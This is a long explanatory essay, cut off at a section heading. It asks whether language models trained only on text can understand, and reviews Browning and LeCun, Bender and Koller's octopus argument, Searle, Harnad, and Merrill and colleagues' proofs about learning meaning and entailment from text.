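# Can Text Alone Produce Understanding? Input Medium and Learning Method in Language Models

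## The claim, the systems it is about, and what "understanding" can mean

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. The network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. The early models learned from text alone, without pictures, sound or a body, and they could still answer questions about colours, shapes and places. Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers disagree about whether such a system understands what its text is about.

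The dispute has practical consequences. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) note in their review *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* that the answer affects how far people can trust such systems to drive cars, diagnose diseases or educate children. It also affects what laboratories build, since a laboratory that expects models to stop learning anything new from text will turn to cameras and robots.

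### The claim and its three strengths

In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, declared that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a person. Jacob Browning, who researches the philosophy of AI at New York University, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, discussed the episode in *AI and the limits of language*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*. They stated the claim bluntly: "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence", however long the training lasts. They wrote that such a system can reach only a shallow understanding.

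Browning and LeCun reject the view that all knowledge is knowledge of true sentences, which implies that someone who had read everything would know everything. On their account, language is one of several ways of recording information. It works well for separate objects, their properties and the relations between them, but badly for an irregular outline, a mechanism in motion or a surfer's movements. Pictures have limits too, since nobody can draw "either Picasso or Twombly". Language also conveys little by itself. Someone who hears that the box was in the pen has to work out from the situation whether "pen" means a writing tool or a playpen. People can use so few words because they share an understanding that they did not get from words. Browning and LeCun therefore argue that a system with only words receives a small part of human knowledge, through a "tiny bottleneck".

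Browning and LeCun still credit such systems with "some genuine understanding," which they compare to that of a student who has mastered the jargon of a subject and little else. Most questions have few right answers and endless wrong ones, so a network that regularly predicts the right one has to learn real skills, such as explaining a joke or solving a word problem.

Other critics go further. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning at all. Call this the *no-understanding claim*. The *ceiling claim* is that text produces some understanding, up to a limit that more text will not raise. The *inefficiency claim* is much milder. It holds that text alone would eventually produce understanding, but far less efficiently than seeing and handling things. Separate names help because people move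 between these positions without noticing.

Different evidence bears on each claim. One undisputed case of understanding in a text-only system would refute the no-understanding claim. No number of such cases would refute the ceiling claim, but its defenders need to name a question or task that no text-trained system will ever manage. Testing the cost claim requires measurement. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) report that language models need several orders of magnitude more language than children do before they begin to pass tests about what other people believe. This gives the cost claim only modest support, because children differ from language models in more than having senses. They also take part in conversations, play with others and start life with inborn tendencies.

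The bottleneck argument alone supports only the claim that text makes learning slower, because a narrow channel can still carry enough information given enough time. To show that text puts a ceiling on understanding, Browning and LeCun need the further premise that some relevant information never gets into text at all. They do say that some things are hard "or even impossible" to express in a given scheme, and their argument depends mainly on that point. Part of their other evidence was about the systems of the day. They reported, for example, that the models had a memory of about a paragraph and lost track of the conversation when a user switched languages. Later models hold far more than a paragraph, and in any case the defects of particular systems at one date cannot establish what training on text will "never" do.

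According to The Decoder's *Why large AI language models don't lead to human-like AI*, LeCun had proposed an alternative architecture of several modules earlier that year. Its central "world model" module learns abstract representations of the world, ignores unimportant detail and uses the rest to make predictions. The proposal changes the network's design and what it learns to do, as well as its input. If such a system outperformed a language model, we could not yet attribute the improvement to the camera input.

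### How a language model learns

Before a language model processes text, a separate program splits it into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 receives as "met", "aph" and "ysics". In the earlier GPT-3, 940 was a single token but 941 was split into "9" and "41", and this inconsistency explains much of why such models struggled with long sums. A mistake that looks like a failure to understand numbers can therefore come from how the program split the digits.

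Training begins with random numbers in the network, so the first predictions are no better than chance. The network receives a stretch of text, such as "The cat is on the", and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares this with the token that actually came next and adjusts the network slightly, so that the same token would get a higher probability another time. Van Duijn and colleagues write the quantity that training maximises as

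L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, the k tokens before it are the context, and Θ stands for all the adjustable numbers. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the network gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; if it gives 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The formula contains no term for truth, usefulness or the state of the world. If the network learns anything about cats, it does so because that improves its predictions of tokens. Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and SmolLM3, an open model from 2025, on 11.2 trillion.

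This stage, pretraining, produces a system that continues text fluently, whether or not the continuation is true or helpful. Developers then train it further, usually on examples of good answers first and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and the training program adjusts it towards those that score well. The scores may come from a second network, which learns to score any answer from human raters' rankings of several answers to the same prompt. In mathematics and programming, a program can instead check whether the solution is correct or the code compiles and return +1 or −1. Training then shifts the model towards the attempts that scored better than its other attempts at the same problem.

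Reinforcement learning complicates the claim. During pretraining, the network only observes existing text, which it can't change. During reinforcement learning, it produces something and gets a result back, even if both are still text. Browning and LeCun described GPT-3 as a system that learns by guessing the next word, and for that model "trained on text" and "trained to predict text" meant nearly the same thing. The two descriptions now differ, because a model that has learned from text alone can still have learned a good deal by trial and error.

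A text-only model is one whose training data contained only text. Many systems that people use by typing don't meet this definition. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that "large language model" now often covers systems that also process images and other kinds of data, and one version of GPT-4 already accepted pictures. Such a system may describe the shape of a capital R perfectly in a typed conversation, but because it was trained on images that include letters, its answer isn't evidence of what text alone can teach. The definition rules out much of the casual evidence on both sides, including failures, since a mistake about shapes by a model trained on pictures is hardly proof that a lack of pictures caused it.

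### Five senses of "understanding"

Philosophers often start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts fit together, but they soon disagree about what else it means. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues ask anyone who makes a claim in this area to specify the system, what it is supposed to understand and what understanding means. They divide accounts of understanding into those about what a system can do and those about what it has inside. A philosopher may add to either a requirement about the system's history or its experience, which makes four senses in all. Browning and LeCun's argument also relies on practical know-how, which deserves separate treatment because it need not show in anything a system says. A circle and the colour red are good test cases because whether a system understands them depends on which sense is meant.

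*Correct performance on new cases* is the sense closest to everyday testing, and what matters most is that the cases are new. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes the distance as half of g times the time squared, ignores air friction and gets 76%. But EQUATION can still compute an answer for a time that is missing from LOOK-UP's table, where LOOK-UP has none. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a real case in which BERT, a language model from Google, came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers then found that words such as "not" in the answer options helped to give away the right one. When they altered the data to remove these clues, BERT fell to roughly the level of guessing.

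A circle suits this sense well. Its definition, the set of points in a plane at the same distance from a centre, fits in a line of text, and a student can derive many facts from it. Text can also convey a lot about red, such as its wavelengths, how it mixes with other colours, and which fruits turn red when they ripen. But some questions about red are hard to ask in words alone, such as "Is this one redder than that one?", which requires two samples or at least measurements of them.

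A system has a *world model* if it has and uses representations that mirror the structure of some part of the world. For the circle, these might arrange positions in a closed loop, so that a point moving steadily in one direction returns to its start. For red, they might arrange colour terms so that red lies nearer to orange than to green. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which a researcher can read the state of the world from the network's activity, from a strong one, in which the representation is also coherent, helps cause what the network does and carries over to new situations. The difference matters for people too. Chen and colleagues observe that we would hesitate to say someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if their brain encoded it but they kept misapplying it. Whether text produces either version, for circles or for colours, is an empirical question.

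*Reference* is the relation between a word or thought and the thing it picks out. Suppose an image classifier labels a picture "class 949". Chen and colleagues ask what makes that output about strawberries. On the historical view, it is about strawberries because the training pictures showed strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. A text-only model has not been trained on pictures, but its training text comes from a long chain of writers, many of whom had seen red things and wrote about them. Some philosophers think this is enough for the model's word "red" to refer to red. Others think reference requires sense organs or an intention to communicate. Perfect circles are a problem for any view that requires direct contact with the thing itself, because nobody has ever encountered one. If people can still refer to a perfect circle, direct contact cannot be necessary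 for every kind of reference.

*Grasp by sensory experience* means knowing what something is like to see or feel. Mitchell and Krakauer report the example of a tickle. People know what the word means because they have bodies, and a language model has never been tickled. In this sense a text-only model does not understand red, and no experiment is needed to show it. A person blind from birth also lacks this understanding but can still know a great deal about red. A circle has no single feel, since one can see it or run a finger round a plate. Chen and colleagues raise the possibility that experience matters only because it usually produces a good internal representation. Perhaps one can build an adequate model of love only by having been in love, but the understanding is the model itself. If so, the question becomes whether a system can build the same representation from text.

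*Practical know-how* covers drawing a circle freehand, or mixing paint until it matches a red door. Browning and LeCun give two examples of a 2022 system that could describe a skill without having it: it could explain long division but not do it, and it could say which words are offensive and then use them. Van Duijn and colleagues report similar, more recent work in which models correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to apply it. These cases are informative, but they give weak support to the claim that text is to blame, because long division and rhyme can be done in text, and a checker can reward a model for doing them correctly. Surfing is a better example of know-how that text cannot supply, though the lack of a body is at least as much of an obstacle there as the lack of data.

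The claim "text alone cannot produce an understanding of red" is true if understanding requires having seen red. It is false, or at least much too strong, if understanding means being able to answer new questions about paint and ripe fruit. If understanding means having a world model, the question is open. The sensory version of the claim is correct, but it helps very little in predicting what the system will get wrong.

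### The circle question

In *Can a text-only model ever understand things the way we see?*, the machine-learning researcher Nagarajan tries to replace the vague question with a two-part one. Could a model that has learned only from text and communicates only in text correctly answer every possible question about a circle? If so, would it understand the circle in the same way as a sighted person who also answers everything correctly? By "understand" he means how a system internally represents and processes information. He asks only whether the model and the person represent the circle in corresponding ways, not whether either has "true" understanding.

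He has three characters answer. The optimist says yes to the first part and therefore yes to the second. He thinks there is only one complete and correct way to understand a circle, so a model that never errs must have found it. The skeptic says no to the first part and therefore no to the second. He expects that such a model may do well for years, but that someone will eventually devise a question it gets wrong because it does not represent the circle spatially. The pluralist says yes to the first part but no to the second, because the model may answer everything correctly in its own way.

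The optimist and the skeptic both assume that perfect answers require one particular kind of representation, and they disagree about whether text can produce it. The pluralist drops this assumption, and the essay's best arguments are about whether that is justified. People cannot picture a sphere in four dimensions, but they can compute its volume. Asked whether a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of iron is heavier, a person who answers correctly reasons that equal masses weigh the same, without consulting the feeling of weight in the hand. A text-only model can reason the same way. The reply is that a mathematician working in ten dimensions may still rely on pictures from three, which a text-only model does not have. That reply has some force, and it leaves the pluralist with the narrower point that at least some questions can be answered without the pictures. The pluralist also concedes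 the cost claim again, accepting that the model may take a convoluted route where a person would see the answer at a glance.

The skeptic can also argue that definitions lead only to more definitions. The definition of a circle uses "point" and "equidistant", which are defined in further words, and the explanations seem never to reach anything outside language. William Molyneux raised a related question, whether a person born blind, who knows spheres and cubes by touch, would tell them apart by sight on first seeing them. Nagarajan reports that modern patients who gained sight could not at first, but learned to within days. The skeptic can cite the initial failure, and the optimist can cite the speed of the learning, which suggests that touch had prepared the patients for it. Neither is strong evidence about text-only models, because the patients had a lifetime of touch and these models have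 none.

No finite test can show that a model can answer "every possible question", but a single question it could not answer however much text it was given would prove the skeptic right. Testing alone can therefore make the skeptic's position less and less plausible but never quite refute it. Settling the second part requires looking inside the network and agreeing on a measure of how similar two ways of representing are. Both parts are still far better questions than the one they replace, because we can say what would count as evidence. Nagarajan leaves red out for this reason. It is unclear whether our answers about red depend on how red looks to us or only on physical facts such as wavelength, and a debate about red soon becomes a debate about consciousness.

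### Three ways a question can be wrong

Some participants think "Can text alone produce understanding?" is a bad question. This objection can mean several things, which call for different changes to the question.

The word "understanding" may be ambiguous. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has found the relevant features inside the network, another points to the system's excellent test scores, a third looks at its training history, and the last asks whether it has ever felt anxious. They could accept all of each other's data and still disagree. Specifying which sense of the word one means usually resolves part of the dispute. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that the philosophical quarrel over language models is "partly a dispute about words".

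The question may also combine several variables. A text-only model differs from a human being in how its input is encoded, in the information that input contains about the world, in how it learns and in whether it ever acts. Browning and LeCun contrast the shallow understanding of language models with what people acquire from watching the world, exploring it, experimenting in it and dealing with others. Because watching changes the medium and experimenting changes the learning method, this comparison does not show which difference is responsible if people do understand more deeply. Separating the variables requires changing one at a time, by presenting the same content in another encoding or by using the same data with another training objective.

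Finally, there may be no observation that bears on the question. Chen and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted way to measure subjective experience, so the claim that a model lacks understanding because it lacks experience cannot at present be checked. Some confident dismissals have a similar defect. They commit what Millière and Buckner call the Redescription Fallacy, inferring that a system cannot have some mental capacity because its workings are "just" statistics or next-token prediction. One could argue in the same way that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a set of hammers striking strings. A description of the parts excludes a capacity only if someone shows that parts of that kind cannot be organised to produce it. Millière and Buckner therefore want evidence from the behaviour and internal workings of trained models, and they doubt that general facts about architecture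 and training objective will settle much. A question that no observation bears on may still be meaningful, but it should not be confused with questions about what a system will be able to do.

### How researchers divide

Mitchell and Krakauer's review shows that much of the disagreement has been of the first kind, with two camps using "understanding" in different senses. One camp cites models' conversation and test scores as evidence of understanding, and expects larger models to do better still. The other says that a model without experience or mental models of the world has learned the form of language and not its meaning. Mitchell and Krakauer tie human understanding to concepts, by which they mean compact internal models that include knowledge of causes and let people predict, generalise and reason about what would have happened otherwise. In early 2023 they judged that AI systems lacked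 these abilities apart from "limited sparks". That judgment was about systems such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and later models have put it in doubt.

They end up with three questions. Is it a category error to speak of understanding in such systems? Do the systems form something like human concepts without physical experience, and do those concepts improve as the systems grow? If the systems don't form such concepts, could enormous sets of correlations do what concepts do? The first question is largely about how to use the word "understanding". The other two can be researched, and the last is close to the pluralist's position on the circle, since it would be odd to still call correlations shortcuts if they did everything that concepts do.

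In May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds language models, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* They asked whether the researchers agreed with a list of contested statements. One was that "some generative model trained only on text" could, "given enough data and computational resources", come to "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Mitchell and Krakauer report that 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

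They also incorrectly give the number of respondents as 480. That many people completed the survey, but Michael and colleagues report results only for the 327 who had co-authored at least two publications in the field's main venues between 2019 and 2022, about 5% of everyone who qualified. The sample leaned towards the United States, which accounted for 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's professional association. Even a perfectly random sample of 327 people would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The results therefore show that the field was divided in 2022, but not which side was larger.

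The statement is weak because it doesn't specify what understanding in "some non-trivial sense" means. One respondent could agree with performance in mind while another disagreed with experience in mind. Michael and colleagues let people mark a statement as ill-posed, but the two percentages add up to 100, so they presumably leave out anyone who did. A companion statement made the same prediction about a model "trained with access to images, sensor and actuator data, etc.", which combines a new medium (images) with the ability to act through actuators, the motors a machine uses to move things. Respondents who thought pictures were enough therefore had to give the same answer as those who thought only action would help.

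## The argument that meaning cannot be learned from text

### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

In 1980, well before today's language models, the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He uses the rulebook to match the characters by shape and choose others to pass out, and the people outside take his answers for a native speaker's. He is running a program, but he understands none of the conversation. Critics replied that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still understand nothing. Other critics suggested putting the room inside a robot with a camera, and he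 replied that the camera would only send the man more symbols. His argument was about computation in general, so anyone who accepts it has no reason to expect that pictures would give a language model understanding that text could not.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad disagreed on that last point, and in 1990 he made contact with the world the centre of the problem. Suppose you have to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each character you look up is defined by other characters, which you then have to look up too, and this can continue indefinitely. Harnad thought this was hard but possible for an adult. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages in much the same way, because they already spoke a language and knew what sort of thing people write about. He was more worried about someone learning Chinese as a *first* language from the dictionary. His *symbol grounding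 problem* is the question of how symbols could get their meaning from anything other than more symbols.

Harnad's own solution was that a few basic symbols get their meaning from a creature's ability to recognise things through its senses, and that the rest can then get theirs from words. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a striped horse". A small stock of grounded words might therefore support a very large vocabulary, which gives text a larger role than the dictionary example suggests. A text-only model starts with no grounded words, but it has much more to learn from than a dictionary, which contains mostly definitions. Ordinary text records what people saw and did and what happened next, and cryptologists succeed partly because they use patterns of that sort. It is unclear whether a learner with no first language could use them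 too.

### The octopus and the Java corpus

The modern version of the argument began in 2018, when a blog post and a response to it set off a long Twitter debate about whether a system could learn meaning from form alone (Michael 2020, *To Dissect an Octopus*). Emily Bender and Alexander Koller then turned one side of the debate into a paper, which won a prize at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) argues that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning" (Bender and Koller 2020).

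Bender and Koller define form as whatever is observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth. A *communicative intent* is what a speaker wants to achieve by saying something, and it is always about something outside language, such as getting the listener to close a window. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, which pairs each expression in the set E with the intents in the set I that it can express. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. Because the same words can serve many purposes, Bender and Koller also recognise a *standing meaning*, which an expression keeps across situations. The standing meaning of "It's cold in here" concerns the temperature. A listener combines it with what they know about the speaker and the room to work out that the speaker wants them to close the window.

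Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place, and it handles small talk well. Then A reports having invented a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how B's attempt turned out. O does not know what a coconut or a rope is, so it can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!", which A may accept because A reads meaning into it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to use them in defence, and this time A will notice that O cannot help.

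Bender and Koller then give a simpler example, in which a language model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. Java is a programming language, and the standing meaning of a Java program is roughly what a computer does when it runs the program. The model receives the code without a compiler (the software that turns code into something a machine can run) and without examples of inputs and outputs. It can be any kind of language model, and its training can last any length of time. The model is then asked to run a program and report the output. Bender and Koller think this request is unfair because nothing in the code indicates what the code does.

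The argument behind both cases has this structure:

1. The meaning of an expression lies in its pairing with the communicative intents that people use it to express.
2. Those intents are about things outside language.
3. A language model's training data contain expressions only, with no record of the intents.
4. A learner that observes only the expressions cannot work out which intents they go with.
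5. Therefore a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller also anticipate the objection that the internet contains an enormous amount of form. They answer that quantity makes no difference, since they don't limit how long O listens or how much Java the model reads. People keep having new things to say about a changing world, so a system that relied on memorised replies would need infinitely many of them.

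### Testing the premises

Defining meaning as involving something outside language, and noting that the training data are language, does not settle whether meaning can be learned from text. Data about one side of a relation can reveal a good deal about the other side. Astronomers, for example, work out what stars are made of from starlight, without a sample of any star. The blogger SE Gyges is therefore too quick to call the argument circular in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, on the grounds that the conclusion follows from the definition and the nature of the data whatever anyone observes. A defender can reply that astronomers first compared starlight with the light of heated substances in a laboratory, much as the cryptologists first learned a language at home. That may be right, but it is a further claim about what a learner can infer and from what starting point. No definition of "meaning"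 establishes that claim, so the argument can fail at premise 4.

A smaller problem with the definitions, which Gyges points out, is that much language is about language. A lawyer interprets the wording of a statute, a critic discusses a poem, and a translator compares two sentences. In these cases the thing "outside language" is itself text, which a text-only model has. Bender and Koller could concede this and keep their thesis for words like "coconut" and "bear", but they would then be claiming only that text cannot teach the meaning of *some* words. Other philosophers reject the definitions and hold that a word gets its meaning from its role in inference, or from a causal chain that runs back through other speakers to the thing itself. For them, premise 2 either is false or does not exclude language models.

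Premise 3 is false of almost any real body of text. Programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that check other code. A test might set x to 3 and then assert that x equals 3. Since people mostly write assertions they expect to pass, a learner who sees many of them gets evidence about what setting a variable does. Web pages also show programs next to their output, sums next to their answers, and recipes next to complaints about the results.

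Bender and Koller anticipated this. In passages that Gyges quotes, they allow that unit tests would give a learner "a weak form of interaction data" from which it might learn what Java means. They say something similar about datasets in which people have labelled one sentence as following from another. A learner with such data has partial grounding, and can learn meaning "to the extent that the communicative intent is represented in that data".

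Bender and Koller's thesis is about *form-only* models, whose data contain nothing that indicates meaning. A text-only model need not be form-only, since they concede here that text can contain grounding, and the unit tests and labels are themselves text. Nobody removes the tests, answers and labels from the internet before training, so probably no one has ever built a large form-only model. Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't settle how much existing text-only models could learn, which depends on how much of this indirect evidence their text contains and how widely it applies.

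In support of premise 4, Bender and Koller cite research on infants. Babies in English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart when a Mandarin speaker played with them in person, but not when they got the same language from television or audio recordings. This is weak evidence about meaning, because the babies were learning sounds. It also fits poorly with an argument about text, because the babies who watched television saw pictures as well as hearing speech, and still didn't learn. They lacked a person who responded to them, which suggests that the learning method matters more than the medium.

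### What a perfect source of assertions can teach

William Merrill and three co-authors turned the unit-test reply into mathematics. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, ask how much a learner could get from assertions at best. They therefore give it something better than any corpus, an *assertion oracle*. This is an imaginary device that answers one kind of question without error: do these two expressions have the same value in this context? The context, κ, is the text before and after the expression. In symbols,

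ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise.

They then define success, which they call *emulation*. One program, which may query the oracle, assigns a representation to every expression. A second program, which may not query it, receives two representations and a context and must always decide correctly whether the two expressions are equal in that context. The learner only has to get these equalities right and never has to connect "4" with four coconuts.

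In a toy language of sums of whole numbers, such as 2+2, the program represents an expression by going through all possible strings of symbols in a fixed order, shortest first, and asking the oracle whether each one equals the expression. For 2+2, it gets its first yes at 4 and stores 4's position in the list. For 3+1, it stores the same position. Two expressions are equal exactly when their stored positions match. The search always ends, because if the program finds no earlier match, it reaches the expression it started from. So emulation succeeds, and the learner recovers every equality between sums from assertions alone. The method works because 2+2 has the value 4 wherever it occurs. Merrill and colleagues call a language *strongly transparent* if every expression in it has the same value wherever it occurs.

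Most languages are not like this. In the programming language Python, x may be 2 in one program and 6 in the next, and in English "she" and "here" change their reference all the time. To show what can go wrong, the 2021 paper constructs a family of small Python-like languages. Each program writes out a number n and defines a function, leq(), which checks whether n is less than a constant M. The programs never include the value of M, which is the same throughout any one language but differs between languages and may be any whole number or infinity. The learner is not told which language it has been given.

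Suppose that M is infinite. Whatever n the learner tries, the oracle confirms that leq() has the same value as True. The learner must eventually stop asking, say after trying every n up to 1,000,000. If M had been 1,000,001, the oracle would have given the same answers, and the learner would have stored the same representations. But leq() has different values in the two languages for every n above a million, so the learner must be wrong about at least one of them. If it asked about larger numbers before stopping, the same problem would arise with a larger M. No program that eventually finishes can therefore emulate the whole family of languages, which is what *uncomputable* means here.

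Merrill and colleagues sketch an English version with two texts that both begin "There is a number". One continues that n is less than that number, and the other continues "Zero equals one". Deciding whether the two continuations are true in the same circumstances again requires knowing the secret number, M. They compare M to a cryptographic key because anyone who has it can easily run all the programs.

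The proof is correct, but it supports Bender and Koller's argument less than it seems to. A learner that could run these programs on a computer would see True or False for each n it tried, which is the same information the oracle gave, and after finitely many runs it would have the same problem. So the difficulty comes from having finitely many observations and infinitely many hypotheses that fit them, not from having only text. Scientists and children face this difficulty too. The other learner avoids it only if somebody tells it what M is.

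The result also depends on the learner not knowing which of infinitely many languages it faces. As the paper notes, emulation is possible for any single language whose values a program can compute, because the right answers could be built in. Even the family of languages used in the proof becomes easy if n has an upper limit, because the learner can halve the range with each question. A limit of a million takes about twenty questions. An actual language model's task is closer to these easier cases. It has to learn existing languages such as English, Chinese and Python, it can draw on the statistical habits of their writers, and it may make mistakes, as human speakers do. The proof does not settle whether such a model can learn one actual language *approximately* from text. Merrill and colleagues list a more tolerant, probabilistic definition of emulation among their open problems. They say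 they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect them to be harder than code.

An appendix to the paper raises a different worry, which is that real corpora have many authors with different beliefs. Suppose that an equality counts as asserted whenever at least one author would accept it. Then even infinitely many assertions cannot settle what sentences mean. If every author thinks that two sentences are false, the equality between them is asserted. It is also asserted if one author thinks both are false and another thinks that only one is, so the two situations leave identical records. This would be a serious problem for a learner that knew only whether anybody had asserted something, but a language model also learns how often people say it and could use those frequencies to distinguish the two situations.

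### Getting entailment out of probabilities

A later proof that takes frequencies into account counts against this argument. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) studies *entailment*. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true, so "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat". The paper proves that, if writers follow certain habits, which sentences entail which can be worked out from the probabilities of texts. An ideal language model, one that has learned those probabilities perfectly, would therefore contain the entailments.

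The simplest case assumes writers who pick at random among the sentences they believe to be true. Then x entails y if and only if

p(xy) = p(xx),

that is, if a writer who has said x is as likely to go on to y as to repeat x. A small example shows why. Say that John has 0, 1, 2 or 3 cats with equal probability, and that there are two sentences, "John has a cat" (A) and "John has at least two cats" (B). A writer may also stop. With no cats the writer can only stop. With one cat there are two options, A and stopping. With two or three cats there are three. A text that starts with B can only come from the last two situations, and there A and B are equally likely to follow. So BA and BB both have probability 1/18, and the test correctly finds that B entails A. A text that starts with A may also come from the one-cat situation, where the writer can repeat A but cannot say B. AA has probability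 17/144, or about 0.12, and AB only 1/18, or about 0.06. The test correctly finds that A does not entail B. It used nothing except how often strings follow one another, and the information was there because the writers were telling the truth about cats.

People do not pick true sentences at random, and they rarely repeat themselves word for word. The main theorem therefore assumes writers who try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice said that cooperative speakers do. For them, x entails y if and only if

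p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

where $ marks the end of the text. The left side compares adding y after x with stopping there, and the right side makes the same comparison after y itself. If the two are equal, y is as redundant after x as it is after y, which means that x had already said it. In a later correction, which the 2024 follow-up paper reports, Merrill and his co-authors weakened the "if" half. Entailment still guarantees that the two sides are equal, but a y that nearly contradicts x can also pass the test.

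Perfect probabilities are hard to obtain. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting alone would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷. A model that generalises could do better than counting, and even a very simple one did in a simulation with three possible worlds and seven utterances. But Merrill and colleagues doubted that the language models of 2022 would estimate probabilities accurately enough for the test. It depends on p(yy), the probability of saying the same thing twice in a row, and a model can estimate such a rare event badly with almost no effect on its training score.

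Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the theory on actual models, from GPT-2 to the largest Llama 2. They used four general collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment, and some artificial sets for particular constructions. On the general collections, the test score separated entailing pairs from the others well above chance. The separation was clearer in models that predicted text better, and it improved during training in the one model they followed step by step. However, entailed continuations were more likely than others in these models, whereas the theory expects them to be less likely because writers should avoid redundant sentences. The expected direction held only for some constructions, such as sentences joined by "and" or "or".

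One likely reason is that people are less economical than Grice's speakers. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and Wikipedia for sentences already entailed by the five sentences before them. They found between about 2 and 19 per thousand, while strictly economical writers would produce at most a few per 100,000. Some writers repeat themselves for emphasis. One restaurant customer, for example, found a lemon in his beer and then added that it was not an orange. Others give their reasons and then state the conclusion. Adjusting the theory to allow for repetition did not explain the reversal. Allowing for explanations might, but that adjustment is only a sketch.

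This is decent evidence that the probabilities in trained models carry information about entailment, but poor evidence for the theory that prompted the search. Some of the effect may also come from overlap in topic and wording. A sentence entailed by another usually shares its subject and many of its words, so even a model that represents nothing about truth could assign it a high probability as a continuation. Merrill and colleagues compared their test with one based on sentence length, which does not rule out this explanation.

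The proof seriously weakens the general form of Premise 4. The premise holds for a learner who sees arbitrary strings, but not for one who sees strings that people wrote for a purpose, because purposes affect which strings occur. However, the proof shows only that a learner can recover a relation between sentences. A system might know that "the red ball is in the box" entails "the ball is in the box" and still have no way of telling a ball from a box. Bender and Koller can therefore keep a narrower thesis, that text gives a learner the relations among sentences but not the relation between sentences and things. People who think meaning consists of relations among sentences will see little left to dispute.

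### The predictions and what happened to them

Besides arguing from definitions, Bender and Koller said what language models would be unable to do. In an appendix, they asked GPT-2, a text-only model from 2019, to complete "Three plus five equals". It did badly, and they wrote that the task was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM". In another appendix, they gave GPT-2 the bear attack from their octopus thought experiment, and it produced useless advice.

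OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, published in late May 2020, a little over a month before the conference, contradicted the arithmetic prediction. GPT-3 was also trained only on text, and only to predict the next token. Given some solved examples in its prompt, it got every two-digit addition in the test right, and about 80% of the three-digit ones. Memory does not explain the three-digit score, though it might explain how a model could complete "three plus five equals eight". OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for the three-digit additions in their test and found fewer than 1% of them. GPT-3 did much worse on longer sums, which suggests that it had learned an unreliable method.

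Bender and Koller could reply in two ways. They could say that GPT-3 produced the right word without grasping its meaning. That is consistent with their definitions, but it implies that the completion was never a test of meaning and that they were wrong to predict that models would fail it. Alternatively, they could say that GPT-3 had read many worked sums, and that these count as grounding. In that case, GPT-3 was not a "pure LM", and neither is any other model trained on ordinary text.

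The catapult case is harder to judge. Gyges asserts that some models trained only on text can explain how to build one. His example comes from an early version of GPT-4, which was asked to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It proposed putting the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and laying the laptop on top of them. Gyges says only that this version "supposedly" learned from text alone, so the example is weak evidence of what a model can learn that way. It does show that at least one model could suggest a sensible arrangement for an unlikely set of objects, which O could not do.

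The octopus story also changes two things at once, because O has no contact with land and has only the private messages of two people. Gyges suggests imagining a cleverer creature that lives for a million years and hears every phone call ever made. It would have heard thousands of people explain ropes, levers and coconuts to someone who had never used them. Bender and Koller let O listen for as long as it likes, but hearing more of A and B's small talk is not the same as hearing about catapults. The story persuades people partly because the messages contain so little information, which is a limit of the content and not of the medium.

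### The parrot, and whether anything could refute it

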